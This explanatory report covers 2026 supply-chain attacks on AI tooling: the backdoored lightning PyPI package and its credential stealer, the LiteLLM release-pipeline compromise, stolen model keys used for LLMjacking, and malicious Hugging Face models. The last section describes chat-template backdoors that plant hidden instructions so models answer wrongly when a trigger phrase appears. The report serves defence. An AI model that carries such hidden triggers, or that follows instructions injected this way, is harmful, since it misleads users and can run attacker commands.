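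It is still unclear how the attacker got these credentials. Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), listed the root cause as under investigation at its last update on May 12. According to Costa, the attacker could have used a leaked token, a hijacked maintainer account or a developer's infected computer. Snyk reports that the release workflow used both the PyPI token and pl-ghost's GitHub token, so a single theft from that workflow could have supplied both. Nobody has published evidence of such a theft.

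### From an import to a running stealer

Plate (2026), in *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, traced what happened when a script imported the library:

1. Python ran the package's opening file from top to bottom, as it does for any package.
2. Lines that the attacker had added to the file started a second Python program in the background.
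3. That program looked for Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. If the machine did not have Bun, the program downloaded it from Bun's official GitHub page.
4. Bun ran an 11 MB JavaScript file hidden in the package. This file was the credential stealer.
5. Meanwhile, the import finished and training began as usual.

The user had little chance of noticing. The malicious versions contained the genuine library, including three months of real improvements, and the launcher discarded anything the background program printed. Costa notes that the stealer would start even if the import then failed, because the added lines came before the library's own setup code.

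A day earlier, attackers had planted a similar program in four JavaScript packages for SAP software, during a campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. Snyk thinks the Python package contained JavaScript because the attacker found it easier to wrap the existing stealer in a small Python launcher than to rewrite it. Plate found that about 183,000 of the program's roughly 216,000 lines were ordinary libraries, including the official ones for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud.

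The malware starts when lightning is imported, according to Semgrep's description of the mechanism and the other analyses, although Semgrep also wrote that installing the package was enough to activate it. If a team installs lightning in a container image without importing it, the stealer does not run during the build. It runs later, in every job that uses the image and imports the library. A job that never imports lightning does not run the stealer, whereas the startup hook in LiteLLM ran even without an import.

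### What the stealer collected

The stealer first searched the machine it was running on. According to Plate, it copied all environment variables and read files from more than 90 known locations, including AWS credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes settings and browsers' password stores. It skipped files larger than 5 MB, so it would have missed the weights of most useful models.

The stealer searched the files specifically for GitHub tokens and for tokens to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, because it could use those immediately to spread. But it sent the attacker everything it had read, so it would also have sent any Hugging Face token in an environment variable.

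If the job had a cloud role, the stealer requested its credentials from the metadata service. AWS's session-token requirement did not prevent this because the stealer was already on the machine. The stealer also tried AWS's similar service for containers, then queried AWS for the identity the credentials belonged to.

When the stealer had working cloud credentials, it used them to search the cloud providers' secret stores. On AWS, it tried to read two such stores in each of 17 geographic regions. Searching only one region could miss a database password kept in another. On Azure, it listed the stores it could find and tried to read every secret in them. On Google Cloud, it fetched the latest version of up to 1,000 secrets.

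This search could give the attacker access that outlasts the role's own credentials, which typically expire within hours. A database password that the role can read, for example, may keep working for years.

#### Secrets in the runner's memory

On GitHub's Linux runners, the stealer also used administrator rights to read the memory of the program that carries out the job's steps. That program receives the job's secrets from GitHub and holds them in memory while the job runs. The stealer picked out every value marked as secret, which could include a publishing token that the workflow's author had meant only for a later step.

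GitHub normally masks secrets in logs by replacing them with asterisks, which helps if a script prints a password by mistake. Masking did not stop the stealer, which copied the secrets from memory and sent them over the network without printing them to the log. Masking cannot remove secrets from memory, since the runner needs the real values to recognise them in the output and to pass them to the steps that use them.

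### One script in three places

In this hypothetical example, a team's fine-tuning script imports lightning, and version 2.6.3 is installed wherever the script runs. The actual stealer looked for every kind of credential in the table.

| Where the script runs | Imports | Main credentials exposed | How long they keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook on a laptop | 1 | The developer's AWS keys, SSH keys and GitHub token | Often until someone replaces them |
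| CI test job | 1 | The job's GitHub token and a package-publishing token | GitHub token: until the job ends. Publishing token: until someone replaces it |
| Training job with 32 GPUs on four machines | 32 | The cloud role, the secrets it can read and the experiment-tracker key | Role credentials: hours. Key and secrets: until someone replaces them |

The laptop may expose the most, even though it has the least computing power, because the developer's own credentials may cover every project that person works on, including ones unrelated to machine learning. The request to the metadata service fails because the laptop has no cloud role. According to Snyk, importing the library once, for example to check its version, is enough to trigger the attack, even if the developer never trains anything.

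The CI job's secrets make it attractive to attackers, even if it only trains on a few test images for a minute and holds no valuable data. Disposable runners do not help much, because wiping the machine afterwards does not recover a stolen token. Publishing releases from a separate job that never imports lightning would help, since the test job's runner would then have no publishing token in its memory.

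In the large job, the launcher starts one Python process for each GPU, so eight processes on each of the four machines import lightning. Each import starts a copy of the stealer. The eight copies on one machine all receive the same temporary credentials from its metadata service. Credentials may differ between machines, but they all give the same permissions because the four machines have the same role. The 32 processes also inherit the same experiment-tracker key.

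The number of imports still matters a little, because the theft succeeds if any one of the 32 copies works, even if others crash. The damage would also be greater if the machines had different roles, or if somebody had copied an administrator's credential file to one of them.

### Broad and narrow roles

How much a thief gains from the cluster depends mostly on the role's permissions. Suppose the company's AWS account holds 200 secrets, such as database passwords and other teams' API keys. The table compares two roles that the same training job could use.

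| | Broad role | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Read all 200 | Read the experiment-tracker key |
| Datasets | Read all | Read the one for this run |
| Checkpoints | Read and replace any team's | Read and write this run's |
| Other machines | Start and stop them | No access |

With the broad role, the stealer can copy all 200 secrets without any further break-in. With the narrow role, AWS refuses almost all of its requests. It may not even get the experiment-tracker key from the secret store. The stealer looks for secrets by asking AWS to list them, and a role can have permission to read one secret by name without permission to list the others. (If the launcher has already put the key into an environment variable, the stealer gets it anyway.)

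Even with a narrow role, a thief can use the role's credentials to read the dataset and checkpoints the job needs until the credentials expire. Someone also has to update the role's permissions whenever researchers switch to another dataset or storage folder. A team that experiments a lot may decide that the convenience of a broad role is worth the risk.

### Where a cluster without internet access breaks the chain

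Some organisations train models on clusters with no internet access and install packages from an internal copy of PyPI. The malicious lightning package could still arrive through that copy, and the first import would start the launcher. But the package did not include Bun, and the launcher could not download it without internet access, so the stealer would run only if the machine already had Bun.

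A container image could defeat this protection if it already contained Bun. Bun might be there for some other reason, or because somebody imported lightning while building the image on a machine with internet access. Costa found that the launcher saved Bun inside the package's own folder, so the image would carry it to the cluster. The stealer could start there, but it would have no way to send out what it found. If somebody had imported lightning during the build, the stealer would already have searched the build machine.

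Partial internet access is riskier than none. Training jobs often fetch code from GitHub, so an administrator might allow GitHub but block most other websites. But the launcher also fetched Bun from GitHub, and the stealer could send data out through GitHub.

### Three routes out

The stealer encrypted what it collected and tried to send it to the attacker's server over HTTPS. Plate describes two fallbacks for when this failed.

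The first alternative let the attacker replace a server that defenders had taken down. If the server's name stopped working, the stealer searched GitHub commit messages (the short notes that accompany code changes) for a new address. It accepted an address only if the attacker had signed it with a secret key, so defenders could not redirect the data by posting a fake one.

The other alternative used the victim's own GitHub account. If the stealer had found a suitable token, it created a public repository there, named it with words from the science-fiction novel *Dune*, and uploaded the data. The traffic passing through a firewall looks much like that of a developer saving code.

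Semgrep counts four routes because it includes uploads to the victim's existing repositories. It also describes the commit messages as a source of stolen GitHub tokens, not of new server addresses. The commit messages may have served both purposes. Plate found that the stealer sometimes wrote a victim's token into a commit message. Another infected machine that had no GitHub token could then find that one and use it to upload data.

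### How the malware spread

The malware entered through a Python package but spread mainly through JavaScript packages. If it found an npm token with the right permissions, it looked up the packages the token could publish. It downloaded the latest version of each, added a copy of itself and a script that ran on installation, and published the result as a small update. On GitHub Actions it could also exchange the job's short-lived identity token for an npm publishing token, so even a project with no stored npm token could be at risk.

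The malware used a GitHub token with write access to write files to the unprotected branches of the victim's repository. It made these changes under the name "claude", as if they came from Anthropic's programming assistant. One settings file made Claude Code run the malware at the start of every session, and another made the code editor VS Code run it when someone opened the project's folder. A colleague who had never installed lightning could therefore run the malware by downloading the project and opening it. Uninstalling lightning would not remove these files.

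The malware also tried to steal the secrets stored in a project's GitHub settings. GitHub shows people with enough access the names of these secrets but not their values, so the malware added a workflow called "Formatter". According to Semgrep, whenever somebody pushed new code, this workflow wrote all the secrets it could use into a file that the attacker could download.

### Intercom and the developer who installed an audio library

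The best-documented victim is Intercom, which makes customer-service software. One of its developers installed pyannote-audio, a library for analysing recorded speech, on a local machine, and the installer also fetched the malicious lightning package as a transitive dependency. Intercom confirmed this to the security company Socket, according to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Spreads to Packagist* (2026).

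The developer's GitHub account then made changes in 11 of Intercom's repositories, as Socket's *Intercom’s npm Package Compromised in Ongoing Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* (2026) describes. Some of these changes added workflows that collected stored secrets. A malicious version of Intercom's JavaScript library, which has about 360,000 downloads a week, appeared on npm at about 15:00 UTC, little more than two hours after the first malicious lightning release. A malicious version of Intercom's PHP library followed at 20:53.

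Accounts differ on how the JavaScript version was published. Socket traced it to a branch, since deleted, that triggered an automatic publishing workflow. Intercom's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-54pg-9963-v8vg*, states that its build pipeline did not produce the malicious version. The attacker had replaced one of the project's workflow files, so Intercom may not count the attacker's workflow as part of its pipeline.

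Intercom had to replace the credentials on all affected systems. It also revoked the Apple certificate it used to sign its iOS library, because the attacker might have copied it. As a result, developers using either of two versions of that library could not build their apps until they updated. Intercom's status updates, collected in *Investigation continues*, reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

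Intercom's case is like the laptop in the example. It confirms that one local installation could lead to malicious releases in two other package registries within a day. There is no comparable public account of a training cluster. Plate, Costa and Snyk describe what the stealer would do on one, but they don't name a cluster where it took credentials.

### Which package, for how long and how many users

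Reports differ on which package the attacker changed. The framework is available on PyPI under two names, lightning and the older pytorch-lightning. OSV's copy of Lightning AI's advisory lists pytorch-lightning as the affected package, and Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes the same package as hijacked. A separate OSV record, *MAL-2026-3201* (2026), names lightning.

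The evidence suggests that only the lightning package was compromised. Snyk checked pytorch-lightning during the attack and found that its newest version was still the clean 2.6.1, and Costa found no upload of 2.6.2 or 2.6.3 under that name. The advisory seems to use the name by which most people know the framework. Because of this mistake, a security scanner that relies on the advisory's entry may look for the wrong package. The entry also lists only 2.6.3 as affected, although the advisory's text names both 2.6.2 and 2.6.3.

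Estimates of how long the malicious versions were available range from 42 minutes to more than two hours. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, gives the shorter figure and credits The Hacker News. In Plate's timeline, version 2.6.2 appeared at 12:45 and 2.6.3 at 12:52, and PyPI blocked both at about 15:00. Sonatype puts the two uploads 13 minutes apart rather than seven. Plate's timeline is more useful because it gives a clock time for each step, though the time of removal is only approximate.

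Blocking the package on PyPI did not remove copies that people already had. Plate warns that pip caches downloaded packages and may reinstall a malicious one from the cache. Snyk found a public lock file containing the hash of version 2.6.3, so that project's installer would have accepted the malicious file.

Figures for lightning's monthly downloads also vary, from 7.9 million (Snyk) and about 8 million (Plate) to more than 11 million (Costa). Including pytorch-lightning does not explain the difference, because its 436,000 downloads a day would bring the total to about 21 million a month.

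These figures cover a normal month and all versions of the package, so they don't measure the number of victims. Snyk's figure of 311,000 downloads a day is about 216 a minute. If 40% to 50% of users took the newest version, as PyPI found for LiteLLM, there would have been roughly 3,600 to 4,500 malicious downloads in 42 minutes, or 11,700 to 14,600 in two and a quarter hours. Some of those would have gone to machines that never imported the library.

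Microsoft saw far fewer infections. It described the activity as "limited to a small number of devices", according to Security Affairs' *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*. Microsoft bases such statements on machines that its security software monitors, so it could have missed training clusters without that software.

### Whether to wait before installing new versions

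Endor Labs flagged version 2.6.2 as malicious five minutes after its release and version 2.6.3 after nine, according to Plate. Snyk says automated scanning detected the malware after about 18 minutes. Even by the longest estimate of how long the two versions were online, a team that waited three hours before installing new releases would have avoided both.

A longer wait is safer because detection is not always so fast, and PyPI has to act on a report before a package is removed. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. These times exclude the period between upload and report. Plate recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours, and PyPI uses three days in its examples.

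PyPI also advises developers to set the waiting period for their whole machine rather than separately for each project. At Intercom, the developer had installed pyannote-audio locally, outside the company's repositories, so a rule in one of those repositories would not have affected the installation. A machine-wide rule could have made the installer choose an older version of lightning.

Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the announcement and exploit it before the team updates. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default, and users can override the delay for a single installation. The delay is also less dangerous for many training jobs than for a public website, because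 strangers cannot send requests to a job on a closed network.

A more basic objection is that waiting works only if someone else installs the new version first. In the LiteLLM attack, PyPI received 13 reports from users, and the FutureSearch engineer noticed a problem when a laptop crashed. If everyone had waited three days, those users would not have run the compromised version, and the warning might have come later.

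Lightning is a counterexample because automated scanners examined the package without waiting for anyone to be infected. Scanners can check every new release even if all ordinary users wait. The objection is stronger for malware that looks harmless to scanners and becomes obvious only when it runs. An attacker could also write malware that stays inactive for a week after its release. A three-day wait would then help only if someone found the malicious code by examining the package.

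## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious release from the official pipeline

On October 21, 2026, an unidentified attacker used LiteLLM's own release pipeline to build, sign and publish a version of the library that contained a credential stealer. The release, version 1.107.0, was published on PyPI and as an official Docker image. In the March attack, TeamPCP had uploaded its files to PyPI with a stolen publishing token. LiteLLM afterward removed permanent publishing tokens and rebuilt its pipeline, and the October attacker took over the rebuilt pipeline.

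### The key that nobody revoked

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account of the attack. It replaced earlier status updates that had proved partly wrong.

On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. The company soon noticed and overwrote the file in the repository's history. It identified the exposed keys that it needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key.

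Revoking a published key is the only way to make every copy useless. Deleting it is not enough, because somebody may already have copied it, and GitHub can keep an overwritten revision available to anyone who knows its identifier.

The master key still worked on October 10, 136 days later, when the attacker used it to enter the agent platform and found a GitHub token, which the platform's agents needed to open pull requests. A token for that job could have had narrow permissions, but this one came from the GitHub command-line tool of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker owner access to every repository. GitHub normally asks people to reconfirm their identity before some sensitive changes, but Wang notes that tokens of this type bypass that check.

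Two earlier attacks had also succeeded because somebody left an old credential active. Ultralytics did not delete a PyPI token it no longer used, and Aqua Security did not cancel all of Trivy's credentials after the first break-in. LiteLLM's mistake is perhaps the easiest to understand, since the team missed only one key. After the October attack, the team decided to revoke every token for every internal system and outside supplier, including those the attacker had probably never seen.

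### From one GitHub token to a release

Wang describes how the attacker turned the owner's token into a malicious release:

1. The attacker added workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories. These copied the secrets that its CI/CD jobs could use.
2. The stolen secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers who helped maintain the project.
3. The attacker proposed a change to the release repository, which holds the instructions for publishing LiteLLM. The change would have made the pipeline fetch the package from a malicious repository, but the attacker could not get the required approval.
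4. The attacker used the owner's token to turn off the approval rules and made the change anyway.
5. On October 21, the attacker started a release with one token and approved it with another.
6. The pipeline fetched the malicious package, signed the release and published it.

Zanki (2026) independently found secret-stealing workflows like those in the first step and reported them in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, an analysis for Socket. The workflows ran around October 10, so LiteLLM might have noticed them in the 11 days before the attack.

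Until that week, an authorised engineer had to start each release, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. The company had just relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often. Now one engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. The attacker may have been waiting for an opportunity like this, but nobody has published evidence of it.

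The stricter rule might not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. Wang thinks the attacker used separate tokens because a release with a normal-looking approval would attract less attention in the logs. The office device would have forced the attacker to make an additional, conspicuous change, which somebody might have noticed.

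### Version 1.107.0 on PyPI and Docker

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, gives the times when users could have installed the malicious files.

| Source of the file | Available from (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 h 44 min |
| Docker registries | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 h 34 min |

LiteLLM noticed the release shortly before 13:00, when it was not yet 6 am in California. The Docker images stayed up longer because the company had to wake the people with access to the registry.

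In March, users of the official Docker image had escaped because it contained pinned, older dependencies. This time the pipeline put the malicious version into the image. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the labels "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all led to malicious images. After March, LiteLLM had begun to lock its numbered Docker releases so that nobody could replace an image after release. Locking protects teams that have chosen an older number, but not teams that ask for "latest", because that label is supposed to move to each new release. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private release were also safe.

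*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis for the security company SafeDep, reports two malicious files that run whenever Python starts. One was a startup hook, like the one in March, that ran the credential stealer, and the other opened a backdoor. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes startup hooks, credential theft and code that the malware loaded from elsewhere.

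The stealer took SSH keys, browser passwords, environment variables, CI/CD secrets and credentials for the main cloud providers. It also queried the metadata service for the machine's cloud role credentials. According to KIberblick, it read AI provider keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database as well.

The Korean post advises victims to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version with pip, probably because pip is a Python program and starting it would run the malware again.

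Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*), or about 470 for each minute it was on PyPI, compared with about 780 a minute in March. The drop is only weak evidence that more users now pin their versions or delay upgrades, because the attacks happened at different times of day and the two counts come from different organisations. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0.

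### How Trusted Publishing works

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused its releases for a week and, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, rebuilt the pipeline from scratch. Publishing moved to a separate repository and the company began signing its Docker images, as Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. The new pipeline also used Trusted Publishing, which works as follows:

1. The project's owner tells PyPI which GitHub repository and workflow may publish the package. This happens once.
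2. When the workflow is ready to publish a release, it asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short statement, signed by GitHub, that names the repository, workflow and branch.
3. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI.
4. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the owner's settings.
5. If they match, PyPI gives the workflow a publishing token that expires after 15 minutes.
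6. The workflow uploads the package.

The pipeline no longer has to store a PyPI token, so a malicious scanner like the one in March would not find one in the pipeline's environment variables. About 45,000 projects had adopted the method by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*.

Trusted Publishing decides who may upload a file. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where the file came from, which people can check after the upload. The pipeline can use the same GitHub identity to make one:

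1. The pipeline builds the package and computes its cryptographic hash.
2. It creates a temporary signing key and shows its GitHub identity token to a certificate service.
3. The service issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The pipeline signs a statement containing the file's name and hash, then discards the key.
5. A public log records the signature, and PyPI publishes the attestation next to the file.

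A user can then hash the downloaded file, compare the result with the signed hash, and see which workflow signed it. This helps only if the user or their tool knows which workflow to expect and refuses anything else.

### What a valid signature proves

An attestation proves that the named workflow signed the file and that nobody has changed the file since. If an attacker replaces the package on a download server, the hash no longer matches. If an attacker uploads a package from a laptop, there is no certificate for the project's workflow.

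The signature does not prove that the maintainers wrote, read or wanted to release the code. It also does not identify who was using the accounts that started and approved the job. In October, the attacker changed the instructions for LiteLLM's pipeline, and the pipeline followed them.

LiteLLM's Docker signatures proved even less than an attestation would have. At the time of the attack, the company signed its images with a stored key, so a signature proved that somebody had the key but did not identify the workflow that used it. Full build provenance was still only planned when Dholakia announced the new pipeline in March. LiteLLM replaced the signing key on October 23 and switched to temporary keys on November 15.

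The new method would probably not have exposed version 1.107.0 either. For a December release, Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) tells users to check that the signature comes from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. The October attacker had changed that repository, so a malicious image built there could have carried a signature from that workflow.

Because LiteLLM keeps its release workflow apart from its source code, the certificate names the release repository that ran the workflow but not the repository that the workflow fetched the package from. A more detailed provenance record can list the source repository as well. A user who required that record to name LiteLLM's usual source repository could have rejected 1.107.0. To get past that check, the attacker would have had to put the malicious code in the real source repository, where many more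 people might have seen it.

### TanStack and agent-framework

An attacker can publish malware through a trusted pipeline without an owner's account. On May 11, 2026, the attackers who had poisoned TanStack's build cache published malicious packages through the project's genuine trusted-publisher link. They needed no permanent publishing password because the link let the pipeline prove its identity, as it would for a normal release.

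The same wave of attacks reached the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM reported that the security company Aikido had found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library Python programs use to call Mistral's models. The malware ran when a program imported the library, so a team that used Mistral's models to write training examples or grade answers could have run it on a machine with access to training data. The malicious library is not evidence that anyone reached Mistral's own training systems.

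LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's web API instead of using Mistral's library. LiteLLM's developers have to write those requests themselves and keep up with any changes Mistral makes, but they have one fewer package to trust.

On November 17, two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI. They were available for less than an hour and were designed to steal Azure and CI/CD credentials. The first reports did not confirm how the attackers had published them.

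### Are attestations worth having?

The table shows whether users would have avoided six malicious releases, or groups of releases, by installing only packages with a valid signature from the project's official pipeline. This assumes that each project had already been signing its releases and that users checked the signatures.

| Malicious releases | How the attacker published them | Blocked by the rule? |
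|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 4–5, 2024 | Official pipeline | No |
| Ultralytics, December 7, 2024 | Old publishing token | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing token | Yes |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Publishing token, according to Snyk | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Official pipeline | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Official pipeline | No |

The rule would have blocked half of the attacks, including two of the most serious on AI libraries. It would also have made the other half harder to carry out, because the attackers had to break into a build system and leave traces there instead of simply uploading a file. Records of workflows, approvals and repository changes let LiteLLM publish a step-by-step account two days after the October attack. Lightning AI was still looking for the root cause of its own attack after 12 days, although the two investigations may have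 differed in other ways.

The argument against relying on attestations is that they change what an attacker has to steal. At LiteLLM, Trusted Publishing removed the PyPI token from the pipeline, but anyone who controlled the company's GitHub organisation could then publish. With one owner's token, an attacker could change the release instructions and turn off the rules that protected them. A stolen PyPI token would only have let the attacker publish Python packages, not change the source code or produce a signed Docker image.

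A valid signature may also lead users to skip other checks if they mistake it for proof that a release is safe, as Jocher seemed to after the Ultralytics attack.

On balance, projects should use attestations, since permanent publishing tokens have caused many of these attacks and replacing those tokens takes little work. But a project also needs at least one check that its GitHub owner cannot switch off. PyTorch's manual release step is one example, and the LiteLLM attacker could not have got past it with a GitHub token alone. The step does slow PyTorch's releases, and it requires a permanent credential that somebody has to guard.

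Users have a simpler protection that works with or without signatures. A one-day delay before installing new versions would have kept 1.107.0 out.

### What thieves did with the keys

At roughly 16:10 UTC, about four and a half hours after version 1.107.0 appeared and about three hours after LiteLLM noticed the attack, Wiz saw somebody testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials could access. A victim who heard the news at once and replaced their AWS keys before then would have been ahead of the first known tests.

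The LiteLLM attacker seems to have had the same interest inside the company. Wang writes that the attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems for more keys, mainly those for AI models.

The security company Sysdig calls this LLMjacking, which means using someone else's access to cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed systems. As with the cryptocurrency mining on Ray clusters, the victim pays for computing power that the thief uses. A stolen key is more convenient for the thief, because it works from any computer and the AI provider does the heavy computing. Mining software has to keep running on the victim's machine, where an administrator may find it.

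The clearest record of such a theft concerns keys that came from a different source. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, an analysis for Wiz, followed two keys stolen from a company that ran software for its customers. The thieves used them in stages:

1. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested keys from several organisations in a sweep that lasted a minute. Each of the two keys got a single request. It asked for Claude Fable 5.1, failed, and tried Opus 5.5, which worked.
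2. For days, a program made between 14 and 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it was still valid.
3. Four days after the first test, someone tried one of the keys on models from many different companies. Almost all of them worked.
4. A few hours later, the bulk use began. Over 30 hours, the thief made about 800,000 requests through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, until the owner's side shut the key down.

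That is more than seven requests a second. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. At a hypothetical average of five cents per successful request, the bill would have been about $36,000.

The owner had four days to act between the first test and the flood of requests, but a single extra request is easy to miss. The test stood out because it came from a home internet connection, while the key had mostly been used from the compromised company's servers. A rule that accepted the key only from the expected servers would have blocked it. The key also allowed requests in any AWS region, and by spreading them across regions, the thief hit AWS's rate limits on only about 6% of requests.

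The defence can be even simpler for a training job that only reads datasets and writes checkpoints. Its cloud role doesn't need permission to call Bedrock, and without that permission, an attacker who stole the role's credentials couldn't use them to call Bedrock either.

### Who buys stolen model access

A thief with a working key can use it or sell access. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described buyers whom AI providers had banned and buyers in sanctioned countries. Neither group can easily buy access legally, so a seller does not have to compete with the provider's normal price.

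Some thieves may want the models' answers for distillation, which means training another model to imitate a large number of answers from a strong one. Anthropic and others have accused Chinese AI laboratories of doing this without permission. OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the companies attacked in October, said distillation was the motive for the attacks on them. Hundreds of thousands of requests to one family of models would be consistent with distillation, but also with a broker serving many ordinary customers.

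Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. They linked the activity to three connected groups that divided the work of finding exposed systems, checking that the access worked and selling it. The count covers only attempts against decoys, so it doesn't show how many real companies lost anything.

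Estimates of the damage vary with the size of the victim. Read and McCarthy cite customers of OpenCode who reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars. In November 2026, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* described fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sysdig estimated in 2024 that one victim could lose more than $100,000 a day if a thief used the most expensive model of the time as heavily as the account allowed. Google, which owns Wiz, and Sysdig both sell protection against these attacks.

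The demand for keys may help explain why attackers went after so many AI companies at once. Read and McCarthy counted nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed break-ins during October, and added three more in early November. The attackers looked for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. One of the nine, Lightning AI, whose training library had carried malware in April, traced the October incident to stolen credentials. Another, the hosting company Zeabur, announced it would close because of the attack.

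## Hugging Face: downloaded models that run code

A fine-tuning job's base model and dataset are dependencies too. They usually come from Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can upload files. A model repository can contain Python programs as well as the model's weights, and some weights files also contain code. In late November 2026, researchers reported two unrelated sets of malicious models on Hugging Face within four days. One set contained a credential stealer written for machines that train or serve models, and the other targeted people who run models on their own computers.

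### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many PyTorch models use it for their weights. It has to handle almost any object that a Python program might create, so a pickle file contains a short list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, describe how loading works:

1. A script asks PyTorch to load the file, and Python starts reading the instructions.
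2. One type of instruction fetches a function by name from a library on the machine.
3. Another type calls that function with values stored in the file.
4. Python uses the results to rebuild the object and returns it to the script.

In a normal model, the second step fetches functions that rebuild arrays of numbers. An attacker can write a file that instead fetches a function for running system commands. The attacker's code then runs during loading, before the script has used the model. It has the script's permissions, so it can reach the same credentials as a malicious library could. Downloading the file without loading it does not run the code. A dataset saved as a pickle file carries the same risk.

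*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly available models used pickle in 2023. It also cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Hugging Face also grew during that time, so the increase does not mean that pickle became more common relative to safer formats.

### Python files in the repository

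Some models have parts that the standard libraries lack, such as a new way of tracking the position of each word. The developer then has to publish Python code that implements those parts. A configuration file in the repository names the Python files. If the user loads the model with Hugging Face's transformers library and turns on the trust_remote_code option, the library downloads these files and runs them with the same permissions as any other Python program on the machine.

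*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hosts. This is a small share of the total, since Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models at the time. But one of the paper's examples is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model, so a team that refuses all remote code may have to give up models it wants. An attacker can copy a popular model, change its Python files and upload it as an improved version, or take over a trusted developer's account and change the original.

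Sometimes the attacker asks the user to run a script. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It included a script that downloaded a credential stealer to Windows machines, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that the attackers had inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy.

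### Chat templates in GGUF files

A language model reads a single stretch of text, so a chat template converts the conversation into that form and marks who wrote each part. The template is a short program in a language called Jinja2, and the software that runs the model executes it before every reply. GGUF, a format for compressed models that fit on ordinary computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files by April 2026, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers make many of these files from models that other people developed.

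Old versions of llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, did not restrict Jinja2 templates, so a malicious one could run any Python code while the model loaded. JFrog, a software security company, notes that versions from 0.2.72 onward prevent this.

The newer attack works even when Jinja2 is properly restricted, because it acts on the model's output. The attacker adds a few lines to the template that insert an extra instruction into the text the model reads, but the instruction does not appear in the chat window. The template itself cannot open files or read credentials. The attack becomes dangerous when a person runs a command copied from the model's answer, or when the model controls an AI agent that can run commands by itself. The command then runs with that person's or agent's permissions.

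Fogel and colleagues tested such templates on 18 models. When the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the researchers measured no difference from the original template, so a team that tries out a model before using it would probably not notice the attack.

Teams mainly use GGUF files to run models, not to train them. A poisoned template is most likely to affect a training project when the team uses a downloaded model to write or grade training examples. Wrong answers could then enter the training data even if no malicious code ran.

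### The credential stealer of November 24

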